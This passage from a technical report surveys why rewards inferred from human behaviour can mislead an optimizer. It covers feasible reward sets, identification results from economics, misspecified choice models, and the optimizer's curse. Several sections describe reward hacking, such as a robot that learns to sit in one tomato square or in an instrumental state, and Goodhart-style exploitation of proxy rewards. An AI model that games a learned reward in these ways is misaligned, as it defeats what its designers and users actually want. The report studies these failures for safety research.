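The inner set $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ contains the rewards that are feasible wherever the unseen actions lead, and the outer set $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$ contains those that are feasible for at least one place they could lead. The reward of 5 and 6 is in the outer set but not the inner one. The two sets are the tightest bounds on the feasible set that anyone can learn from the recordings, and they coincide with full coverage. One of the paper's algorithms also allows for limited samples, so that with high probability the true feasible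 set lies between its two estimates. The algorithm can then classify a reward from any other method as feasible, infeasible or undecided.

The inner set has a serious defect when the only recordings come from a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same situation. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the inner set then gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative, in every state the expert visits. This is because a reward in the inner set must make the expert's action optimal under every possibility the recordings leave open, including that an untried action leads to exactly the same place. The two futures would then be equally good, so the expert's action could be optimal only if its immediate reward were at least as high.

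This rules out any reward that involves a sacrifice. Steinhardt and Evans describe a worker who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, and whose true reward favors slacking off on each of those 99 days. If nobody has recorded where slacking off leads, the inner set excludes that true reward. It always includes the trivial reward, because the expert's total of 0 is the maximum whatever the dynamics are. The rewards certain to be feasible are therefore biased toward restating what the expert did, and Lazzati and colleagues note that this brings IRL closer to plain imitation. If researchers learn from recordings of someone else that an alternative leads somewhere different, the inner set can include rewards under which the expert gives up something now for something later.

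### Rewards that nearly fit

Real fits are never exact, and a yes-or-no test treats a near miss like a complete failure. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace the test with a score, the regret that the expert would have if the candidate reward were the true one:

$$C(R) = \max_\pi J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi^E)$$

A score of zero means that the reward is feasible, and a higher score means a worse fit. Learning the whole feasible set can require observing the expert at least once in every state, even when rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. Scoring one candidate reward at a time avoids this requirement in the linear case.

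In one example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Its score is 0.01, which is a much better fit than the score of 1 for a candidate that gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. But a third candidate, which gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 0 and the soup 1, also scores 0.01. If the first candidate is the true reward and an optimizer uses the third, it serves soup. The regret is then 1, the largest possible, whereas copying the person's choice would have given a regret of 0.01.

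When the recordings leave the dynamics partly unknown, the score is unknown too. Lazzati and colleagues compute the best-case and worst-case scores over all the dynamics that fit the recordings. For the reward of 5 and 6, the best-case score is 0, which occurs if the right turn also leads to the harbor. If the only other possibility is that it leads to the mall, the worst-case score is $0.9 \times 6 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0.9$. Rewards with a worst-case score of zero form the inner set, and those with a best-case score of zero form the outer set. Accepting a small positive worst-case score admits some rewards that involve sacrifice, but it loosens the fit.

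A reward with a perfect score can still be unsafe to optimize, as Lazzati and colleagues explain. A feasible reward may have several optimal policies, and all but the expert's may be terrible under the true reward. Even if the expert's policy is the only optimum, a real optimizer stops at a policy that is nearly optimal under the inferred reward, and that policy can be bad under the true one. Optimizing would be safe if every nearly optimal policy visited almost the same states and actions as the expert, but then it would add little to imitation.

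They also prove that no algorithm can always find a reward that gives approximately the right return for every policy, even if it knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly. Suppose some other policy visits none of the expert's states, and returns can be as high as $H$. The expert's behavior is consistent with a reward that gives the other policy a return of 0 and with another that gives it a return of $H$. Any single estimate of that policy's return is off by at least $H/2$ under one of these rewards.

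### The same problem in economics

Economists have studied this problem for decades in dynamic discrete choice models, where people or firms repeatedly choose among a few options and take the future into account. Each option has a payoff plus a random shock that the analyst can't see. When the shocks follow the usual distribution, the choice probabilities have the same form as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

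With $A$ actions and $X$ states there are $AX$ unknown payoffs, but choices supply only $(A-1)X$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $X$ free numbers, one per state, just as potential shaping has one free $\Phi(s)$ per state. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, express this by choosing a reference action $J$. In this report's notation, with $R_a$ for the list of payoffs of action $a$ in every state and $P_a$ for the matrix of its transition probabilities,

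$$R_a = M_a R_J + b_a, \qquad M_a = (I - \gamma P_a)(I - \gamma P_J)^{-1}$$

The data determine $M_a$ and $b_a$, but not $R_J$. Choices show how much better one option is than another, taking the future into account, but not how good either is in absolute terms. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming a normalization, such as setting one kind of cost to zero.

Whether the normalization matters depends on the question. A prediction about behavior after some change is safe if it comes out the same for every possible $R_J$. Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive conditions for this, which the junction illustrates:

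| Change | Do all fitting rewards agree? | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Known payment | Yes | A toll of 0.5 on the left turn cuts its lead from 0.9 to 0.4 under all of them |
| Removing an action | Yes, if the other actions lead where they did before | If the city bans left turns, everyone turns right |
| Percentage change in one payoff | Generally not | Doubling the payoff of the left turn leaves its lead at 0.9 under the true reward but raises it to 9.9 under the shaped one |
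| New action | Generally not | A new road to a cinema worth 3 loses to the harbor's 4.5 under the true reward but beats the single-number reward's 0.9 |
| New dynamics | Generally not | After the closure, the true reward favors the mall and the shaped reward favors circling |

If only the dynamics change, the rewards are guaranteed to agree only if every $M_a$ stays the same, which is a demanding condition. Correct assumptions about the form of the payoffs can make more predictions reliable. But Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a change's effect on people's welfare can remain undetermined even when its effect on behavior is determined. Regret is a welfare quantity, so it can remain undetermined too.

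In a model of firms entering and leaving a market, the analyst has to assume a value for the entry cost, the running cost or the scrap value (what a firm recovers when it leaves). If the analyst sets the scrap value to zero when it is really positive, entering looks less attractive than it is, so the estimated entry cost has to be low, or even negative, to explain why firms enter. The model still fits the observed choices perfectly. But if the estimated entry cost is negative, a subsidy that cuts it by some percentage makes entry less attractive in the model, which can then wrongly predict that the subsidy reduces entry.

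Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar result in real data on American farmland when they compared two models of how field owners decide whether to plant crops. The earlier model set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, and the new one estimated them using land prices. Both models predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses to an increase in the cost of replanting crops, which resembles a fertilizer tax, and some of those responses went in opposite directions.

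In a later paper, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues avoid choosing a normalization by computing the whole range of outcomes that the data and assumptions allow. For a single quantity such as average welfare, the range is an interval, which may be too wide to be useful but shows how much of a prediction comes from the data.

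### Whether simplicity picks out the right reward

A preference for simple rewards rules out contrived ones, such as a quarry worth 1,000 behind a road worth −1,000, but it only sometimes selects the right one. If an analyst knew the exact reward for one, two and three bags of fertilizer, the simplest polynomial through those values would be the true reward, and it would correctly predict disaster at twenty bags. This works because the true reward keeps the same simple form far beyond the data. If the crop instead failed suddenly at six bags, the same preference would select the same curve, which would be wrong at six bags.

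At the junction, choosing the simplest reward that fits the behavior gives the wrong one. The true reward has two nonzero values, 5 for the harbor and 4 for the mall. The reward of 0.9 for turning left has only one and fits the choices of logit drivers exactly as well, but it makes the optimizer drive in circles after the closure. For perfectly optimal drivers, the simplest feasible reward is zero everywhere.

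It is sensible to assume that people care about where they end up and not about turning left, so the reward should depend only on the destination. But that assumption is about what drivers value, and it doesn't follow from a preference for simple rewards. (Priors and penalties that encode such assumptions can support real guarantees if the assumptions are true.) It also doesn't determine the right choice at the junction. The simplest reward that depends only on the destination is 1 for parking at the harbor and 0 for parking at the mall, so after the closure, going to the mall gives no more reward than circling forever.

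The farmland study offers a little evidence about how simple assumptions fare in practice. The earlier model made one of the simplest, setting unknown switching costs to zero, because the literature offered little guidance on better values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested the zeros by using land prices to measure what owners expected to earn from their fields, and rejected them. The test depends on further assumptions about how land markets work, and one application can't show how often simple choices fail. But finding the error required a different kind of data, because planting decisions don't determine the values that the model had set to zero.

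## When the model of how people choose is wrong

A reward inferred from a wrong model of how people choose can fit their behavior perfectly in every state and still produce the worst possible policy when optimized. In the previous section, many rewards fit the behavior even though the model was correct. When the model is wrong, more data can make the analyst more confident in a false reward.

### Mistaking a means for an end

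Philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a woman named Miriam who gets a flu shot. Being vaccinated isn't rewarding to her in itself, but she wants to avoid the flu. An IRL method might infer that she finds the vaccination itself rewarding, and an optimizer would then want her vaccinated even if she were already immune. (A method that modeled the effect of the shot on her flu risk could avoid this mistake.)

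The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself. Its value $V$ also includes the reward that a person expects to follow from it. An inferred reward conflates the two if it gives a state credit for what the state leads to. A simple way to write this is

$$\hat R(s) = R(s) + \alpha V(s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the degree of conflation.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a world with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and a terminal state with a large positive reward $M$. Entering the instrumental state is worthwhile, despite its negative reward, in order to reach the terminal state.

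For example, let $M = 20$ and suppose that a robot in the common state has a 1-in-100 chance per step of reaching the instrumental state. There it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which leads back to the common state. The robot is meant to keep repeating this cycle. An average cycle takes 102 steps and earns a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

A robot in the instrumental state earns 19 within two steps. It earns 0.37 in two steps on average, so the instrumental state is worth 18.6 more than the common state. The table sets the value of the common state to zero and adds about a tenth of each state's value to its reward.

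| State | Average steps per cycle | True reward | Value | Inferred reward, $\alpha = 0.107$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | 1 | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Terminal | 1 | 20 | 19.8 | 22.1 |

The inferred reward is still far higher in the terminal state than in the other two. But staying in the instrumental state now gives an inferred reward of 1 per step, while the cycle gives only 0.23. The optimizer therefore stays in the instrumental state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible long-run average in this world.

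The optimum switches once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.065. As leaving the common state becomes rarer, this threshold approaches $1/(M-1)$, which is about 0.05 for $M = 20$ and 0.0005 for $M = 2{,}000$, so a very slight conflation can change the optimum when $M$ is large.

The algebra depends on the robot being able to collect the mistaken reward at every step by staying where it is, and on the true reward coming so rarely that its average per step is small. If the robot had to leave the instrumental state after one step, it could collect the mistaken reward only by going around the cycle, which is what people want it to do.

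Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use a ladder in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to illustrate the problem. The ladder is useful because of where it leads. If the inferred reward gives a little credit for being on the ladder, and points are rare, an agent may earn more of that reward by staying there than by continuing the game.

### How comparisons produce this mistake

Reward learning from comparisons usually assumes that people add up the reward within each segment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider people who also think about what comes next. Such a person scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward along the way plus the value of the state where it ends:

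$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

For example, someone comparing two stretches of a chess game will probably prefer the one that ends in a winning position, even if neither includes the win.

Suppose people compare single snapshots of the three states and choose by value, with logit noise. They choose the terminal state over the instrumental one 77% of the time, and either of them over the common state almost always. A learner that assumes people choose by reward infers $\hat R = V$, up to a constant. This reward predicts the choice rates exactly for every pair of states. But it gives 18.6 per step for staying in the instrumental state and only 0.38 per step for the cycle, so the policy that maximizes it stays in the instrumental state and again earns a true reward of −1 per step.

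Lack of coverage does not cause this failure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's theorem about reward learning also assumes comparisons that connect all the states.

Longer segments reduce the error, because reward accumulates at every step while the anticipated value counts only once. Ten steps in the instrumental state score $-10 + 18.6 = 8.6$, and ten steps in the common state score 0. The learner therefore infers a reward of 0.86 per step for the instrumental state, which is still high enough to keep the optimizer there if the other two rewards are correct. With segments of 16 steps or more, the inferred reward is low enough that the optimizer goes around the cycle.

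When segments are of different kinds, the inferred reward can depend on which pairs the person is shown. Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which one action has a reward of 0 and another a reward of 0.5. If the first action appears in a segment that ends in a state worth 1, and the second in a segment that ends in a state worth −1, the segments score 1 and −0.5. A logit chooser then prefers the first segment 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the data, the learner infers a higher reward for the worse action, even though the person's beliefs about the future are correct.

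People do seem to take the future into account. Marklund and Van Roy point to earlier experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which reward functions learned under the standard model reflected anticipated rewards. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that people judging a language model's partly finished reasoning often prefer a segment because they can imagine it turning out well.

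### When the same mistake is harmless

Yet the standard model often works. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They assume that people judge each decision by how far it falls short of the best one available. The optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, measures this shortfall and is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The same group had earlier found that this model predicts human preferences better than the standard one.

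A learner that mistakes the advantage for the reward also adds value to the reward, but in a safer way. The advantage adds the value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one, so it is a form of potential shaping and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The conflated reward adds a share of the value at every step without subtracting it. In the three-state world, an optimizer given the advantage moves on from the instrumental state, because staying has an advantage of −1.19 and moving on has an advantage of 0.

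This protection is exact only if the learner recovers the advantage without error. If small errors give any loop a positive total, an optimizer that treats the learned function as a reward can circle forever. Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using preferences generated from the advantage. Across 1,080 runs, they compared optimizing the learned function as a reward with taking the action it rated highest. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. They conclude that treating the advantage as a reward isn't ruinous on average but often introduces an arbitrary bias toward ending a task or never ending it.

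The protection also requires people to have correct beliefs about the environment. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot out on the right. The person therefore prefers segments that head left. A learner that interprets these preferences as advantages, and assumes the person understands the grid, infers a large reward for moving left at the edge. The robot then keeps walking into the wall.

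An optimizer can pursue a means instead of the end even when its reward was learned with the correct choice model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a grid world where a robot earns reward for watering each tomato once. After 1,800 comparisons, one method had learned to reward every entry into a square with a tomato, and its policy stayed in one such square. The simulated judges chose by the true total reward with logit noise, as the learner assumed. The comparisons had mostly shown that visiting more tomato squares was better, which fits both the true reward and the learned one.

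### How far behavior may depart from the model

IRL from demonstrations has its own version of the problem. With unrestricted rewards in a fixed environment, the logit model can fit any behavior $\pi$ that gives every action some probability. One reward that does so is

$$\hat R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

The most common action in each state gets a reward of 0, and every other action gets a negative reward. The best possible return from any state is then 0, so $Q^*$ equals $\hat R$ and the logit rule reproduces $\pi$ exactly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that people choose by the logit rule. In each state, the optimizer always takes the action the demonstrators took most often.

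De Font-Reaulx mentions a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. Suppose this person smokes on 80% of evenings. Fitting the logit model with $\beta = 1$ gives smoking a reward $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than not smoking. A copy of the person would smoke on 80% of evenings, whereas an optimizer would have them smoke every evening. Removing the noise helped in the fertilizer example because the farmers' most common choice was also their best one, but here it removes the only evenings when the person made the better choice.

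Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an earlier version of the result for logit choice, which says that with unlimited data, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies only if demonstrators take optimal actions most often. This allows for many kinds of noise, since the probabilities needn't follow the logit formula. But it doesn't allow for a systematic mistake that people make more often than not, and a single such mistake in an important state can make the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward a bad one.

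Some demonstrators are still learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that such a demonstrator's average regret approaches zero over time. Under this assumption, the demonstrator's behavior generally reveals only which action they prefer in each state, as a perfectly optimal demonstrator's would.

A learner can also infer a distorted reward when it has the wrong model of how people respond to risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulated people who follow prospect theory, which means they weigh losses more heavily than gains and give probabilities the wrong weight. A learner that assumed people maximize expected utility chose worse actions than one that modeled prospect theory, and more data didn't close the gap. The results suggest that the expected-utility learner explained cautious choices by distorting the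 reward. When the simulated people did maximize expected utility, however, that learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate.

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it may not. When actions are continuous, for any dataset and assumed model there is a demonstrator whose behavior differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration.

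This demonstrator is contrived, because their behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters of the reward and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

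where $\pi^*$ is the person's real behavior, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model at the true parameters, and the average on the right is over states the person visits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the likelihood of an action falls as the parameters move away from their best values. The bound requires this curvature to be positive everywhere, which roughly means that once a change in the reward has made an action less likely, more of the same change can't make it likely again. It also assumes that the data identify a single reward.

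In one experiment, ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The pad's horizontal position was the unknown reward parameter. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank steadily as the assumed model of the players changed from near-perfect play toward a model trained to imitate them.

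This is good evidence that better models help when the reward has a simple known form. With $c = 1$ and an average divergence of 0.02, the bound on the squared error is 0.04, or a typical error of up to a fifth of the screen's width. But this bounds the error in the parameters, and certifying an optimum requires a bound on regret. Hong and colleagues point out that they can't bound performance without knowing where the reward will be used, because some environments amplify small differences between rewards. In the three-state world, for example, an error of about 2 in two of the rewards leads to the largest possible regret.

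### Why behavior can't separate values from mistakes

Assuming a model of people's mistakes can be risky, but behavior alone is not enough to learn the model along with the reward, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a short version of the proof. A person's planner is the rule that turns their reward into behavior. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior.

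The driver who always turns left toward the harbor could be rationally maximizing a reward that is 5 for the harbor and 4 for the mall. The driver could also have rewards of −5 and −4 and always choose the lower one. Or the driver could have no preference and turn left out of habit. All three explanations predict the same turns, but an optimizer given the second reward would go to the mall.

Watching the driver in other environments doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a perfect minimizer of the negative of the true reward behaves like a perfect maximizer of the true reward in every environment. Shah and colleagues note that assuming people plan the same way across tasks therefore doesn't rule it out either.

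Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A complete description of a person's true reward and planner is enough to work out their behavior, so the shortest description of the behavior can be at most slightly longer than that one. "The person always does this, whatever the reward" adds only a few words to the description of the behavior. The reward minimizer adds only two minus signs to the true explanation. We therefore can't rely on simplicity to favor the true explanation, and it may favor a false one. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, explain that the true reward and planner together contain strictly more information than the behavior, so the extra information has to come from another source.

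The missing assumptions are called normative assumptions. An example is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is a bad thing. People make such assumptions about each other so routinely that they rarely notice them. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) argues that the assumptions needn't be as strong as perfect optimality. An analyst can fix some parts of the planner and infer others, such as a particular bias. Even the weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the reward minimizer. Reward inference can therefore still work despite the impossibility result, but only if the assumptions are right.

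### What a better choice model has to get right

With comparisons, the bootstrapped-return model can separate the reward from the value that people anticipate. In the three-state world, suppose people compare two steps that both end in the instrumental state, the first starting there and the second starting in the common state. The anticipated value is the same for both, so it cancels. The first step scores 1 less than the second, and people prefer the second 73% of the time. From this, a learner can infer that the instrumental state is worse than the common one, which the snapshots had hidden.

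Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between possible futures. The second is that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it, and that where a segment ends has no permanent effect on this imagined future. If a reward function and a value function together explain all of the person's preferences between segments, then that reward function correctly expresses what the person wants, even if the person has false beliefs about the environment.

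In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both. But when segments ended in different states, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the grid had only 25 states. Learning was slower when the anticipated values were larger and faster when both segments ended in the same state.

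The model also covers people who ignore the future, since the learner can set the value function to zero. It fails for people who judge decisions by advantage and have false beliefs. Their false beliefs become part of the inferred reward, as with the robot that walks into the wall. The theorem applies only to comparisons where people can see what happened. A demonstration shows what someone did, but doesn't necessarily reveal whether they were happy with the result.

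A richer model of how people choose can describe particular biases in their demonstrations. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that getting just the type of bias right led to much better inference than assuming noisy rationality. Assuming the wrong type of bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who stays up late because they underestimated how long a paper would take. A model that attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An optimizer might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

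Another option is to learn the biases from tasks where researchers already know what people want. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan in such tasks, then used it to infer rewards in new ones. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so inexactly that an exact planner with a slightly wrong model often did better. Schwarzer and colleagues skipped the planner and trained a network to predict rewards directly from behavior. Their method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark and also worked on simulated robot tasks. It requires people to behave in new tasks as they did in the tasks with known rewards. It also needs reward labels for the kinds of states the optimizer will later visit, though the behavior itself doesn't have to include those states.

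Researchers can also change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to follow a particular choice model and redesigned the questions they answered, which brought their choices closer to what the learner assumed. This avoids having to discover how people naturally choose, but it works only for data collected this way, not for behavior already recorded.

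## Why maximizing an estimate selects its errors

No amount of data would correct the mistaken rewards in the last two sections. But maximizing can also go wrong when every estimate is correct on average. Some estimates will be too high by chance, and the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one of them.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. They prove that if an analyst takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate, that option's true value will on average be lower than its estimate.

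The proof takes a few lines. Let $R_i$ be the true reward of option $i$ and $\hat R_i$ its estimate, where an option can be a single action or a whole policy. The estimates are unbiased, so each one averages out to the true reward. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is really best. Then $\hat R_{i^*} \ge \hat R_j$ and $R_{i^*} \le R_j$, so

$$\hat R_{i^*} - R_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat R_j - R_j$$

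The true rewards alone determine $j$, so the right side averages zero. The disappointment on the left side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if another option ever gets a higher estimate than $j$. The errors don't have to be independent or follow any particular distribution.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, there are three options with a true value of 0, and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. It rises to about 1.5 with ten options, 3.2 with a thousand and 4.9 with a million. This growth is slow, roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ for $n$ options, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. (Plans that share most of their steps also share most of their errors, so the disappointment is smaller than for the same number of independent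 options.)

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. For two options whose true values are $\Delta$ apart and whose estimates have the same unit noise, the expected disappointment is $e^{-\Delta^2/4}/\sqrt{\pi}$. That is 0.56 for equal options, 0.21 for a gap of 2 and 0.01 for a gap of 4. Smith and Winkler had illustrated the same pattern with a simulation, but an error in it made the disappointment figures wrong. They corrected the figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) and confirmed that disappointment still shrinks as the true values move apart.

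For whole policies, the disappointment equals the second term in the regret bound from the first section, the amount by which the inferred reward overvalues its own optimum. But disappointment can occur without regret. If three options are all worth 0, choosing the one with the highest estimate causes no regret, however inflated that estimate is.

### Why the noisiest options win

Regret becomes a problem when some estimates are noisier than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's result, describes ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest label was 60, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label would have received 45 coins instead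 of 50. At least one of the nine noisy labels would exceed 50 in about 94% of draws.

An inferred reward is noisiest for states that nobody demonstrated. Suppose there are 100 demonstrated options, each truly worth 1, and 100 undemonstrated options, each truly worth 0. All the estimates are unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the demonstrated options and 1 for the others. The highest estimate will be about 1.25 among the demonstrated options and about 2.5 among the undemonstrated ones. The optimizer will almost certainly choose an undemonstrated option and get 0 instead of 1.

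An optimizer can even choose a harmful option over doing nothing. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes things worse by $e$, measured with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $e$. The measurement is unbiased, but about 16% of the time it is positive, and a system that accepts every apparent improvement will then adopt the change. In those cases, the measurement is too high by $1.53e$ on average.

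### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior, a distribution that expresses what values were plausible beforehand. If the prior for an option is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate has independent normal error with variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected estimate is

$$\tilde R_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\left(\hat R_i - m\right)$$

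This pulls the estimate toward the prior mean, and pulls harder when the noise is large relative to the real differences between options.

Suppose experience shows that boxes like these contain 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The error on the noisy labels has a variance of 66.5, so the formula corrects the label of 60 to about 49, and the exact box, at 50, is now the better choice. If the standard deviation of the contents were 8, the corrected estimate would be about 52, and the noisy box would look better again.

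The correction removes the curse if the corrected estimate $\tilde R_i$ is the average true value of option $i$ given all the estimates. Any rule that picks an option using only those estimates then gets a true value that equals, on average, the corrected estimate of the option it picks, so the expected disappointment is zero. This requires the prior to match the actual distribution of true values, and the assumed error distribution to match the actual errors. If values or errors are correlated across options, the analyst also has to model the correlation.

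The guarantee holds on average over many decisions, but not for every set of true values. Suppose three options are all worth 0, the analyst's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The highest corrected estimate is still 0.42 too high on average.

When all the options have the same prior and the same noise, the correction lowers high estimates without changing their order. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a formula for how much of the winner's lead is real. Let $\kappa_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The winner's estimate exceeds the average by $\kappa_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real. With a thousand options and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the estimated lead is about 4.6 and the real one about 2.3. The best option would be about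 3.2 above average, so choosing by a noisy estimate loses about 0.9 but is still far better than choosing at random.

### Whether the correction works for inferred rewards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. One of Arbital's examples is IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Programmers can pad their code on purpose, but Goodhart's Curse can occur without anyone trying to cheat.

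Others argue that statisticians solved this problem long ago. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the solution "rather straightforward", and some later writers on alignment say that only an agent that does its statistics badly would suffer from the curse. The methods are standard. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and an article the blogger co-wrote a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the true values as draws from a shared distribution.

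The mathematics is undisputed, but its usefulness for an inferred reward depends on whether anyone could have the right prior and error variances for states that nobody demonstrated.

In the earlier example, the true values of the 200 options have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With these numbers and the right error sizes, the formula lowers the best familiar estimate from 1.25 to 1.22 and the best undemonstrated one from 2.5 to 0.9, so the optimizer correctly chooses a familiar option. But the analyst has to know that the errors are ten times larger for the undemonstrated options, and held-out demonstrations measure errors only for the demonstrated ones. If the analyst assumes that the errors are equally small everywhere, the formula lowers the estimate of 2.5 only to 2.4, and the optimizer again chooses an option worth 0.

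Where behavior provides no evidence, $\sigma^2$ is effectively infinite, and the corrected estimate is the prior mean. Twenty bags will still look best if the prior assumes that more fertilizer is always better, but not if it assumes that large amounts harm the crop. The farmers' choices among one, two and three bags can't show which prior is right.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, the version of Goodhart's law in which the measure is just the true value plus noise. *AISC team report*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research program, gives two practical reasons for doubt. First, good priors are hard to specify, and the agent relies heavily on its prior about how far to trust the proxy because the best actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have data. Second, the exact calculation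 may require too much computation.

The remedy is more promising when there is a record of similar cases. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study online experiments at Meta, where the company tests many changes and launches the ones that look best. Results from other experiments can inform the prior. Even so, they warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection, and they propose a method that adjusts shrinkage for each experiment. For inferred rewards, there is no comparable record of true rewards in states that no one has reached.

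Another common remedy is to choose an option using one part of the data and evaluate it using another, so that the same chance errors can't affect both steps. This works for chance errors, but not for a mistake that both parts share. The fertilizer line is an example, since a second sample of farmers choosing among the same three amounts would produce nearly the same line.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that shrinkage itself can cause such a mistake. In its example, an agency assigns refugees to city A or city B, and has historically sent nearly everyone to B. A person's outcome is $bx$ in either city, where $x$ is a personal trait that averages zero. The data show that the trait matters in B but provide little evidence about whether it matters in A. Ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients toward zero,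 splits the effect in half, attributing $b/2$ to the trait in general and $b/2$ to an additional effect of the trait in B.

The model therefore predicts that people with a negative $x$ would do only half as badly in A, so the optimizer assigns them to A. This doesn't actually change their outcomes. The predicted average outcome is too high by about $0.2b$, and a model trained on a separate sample has the same error.

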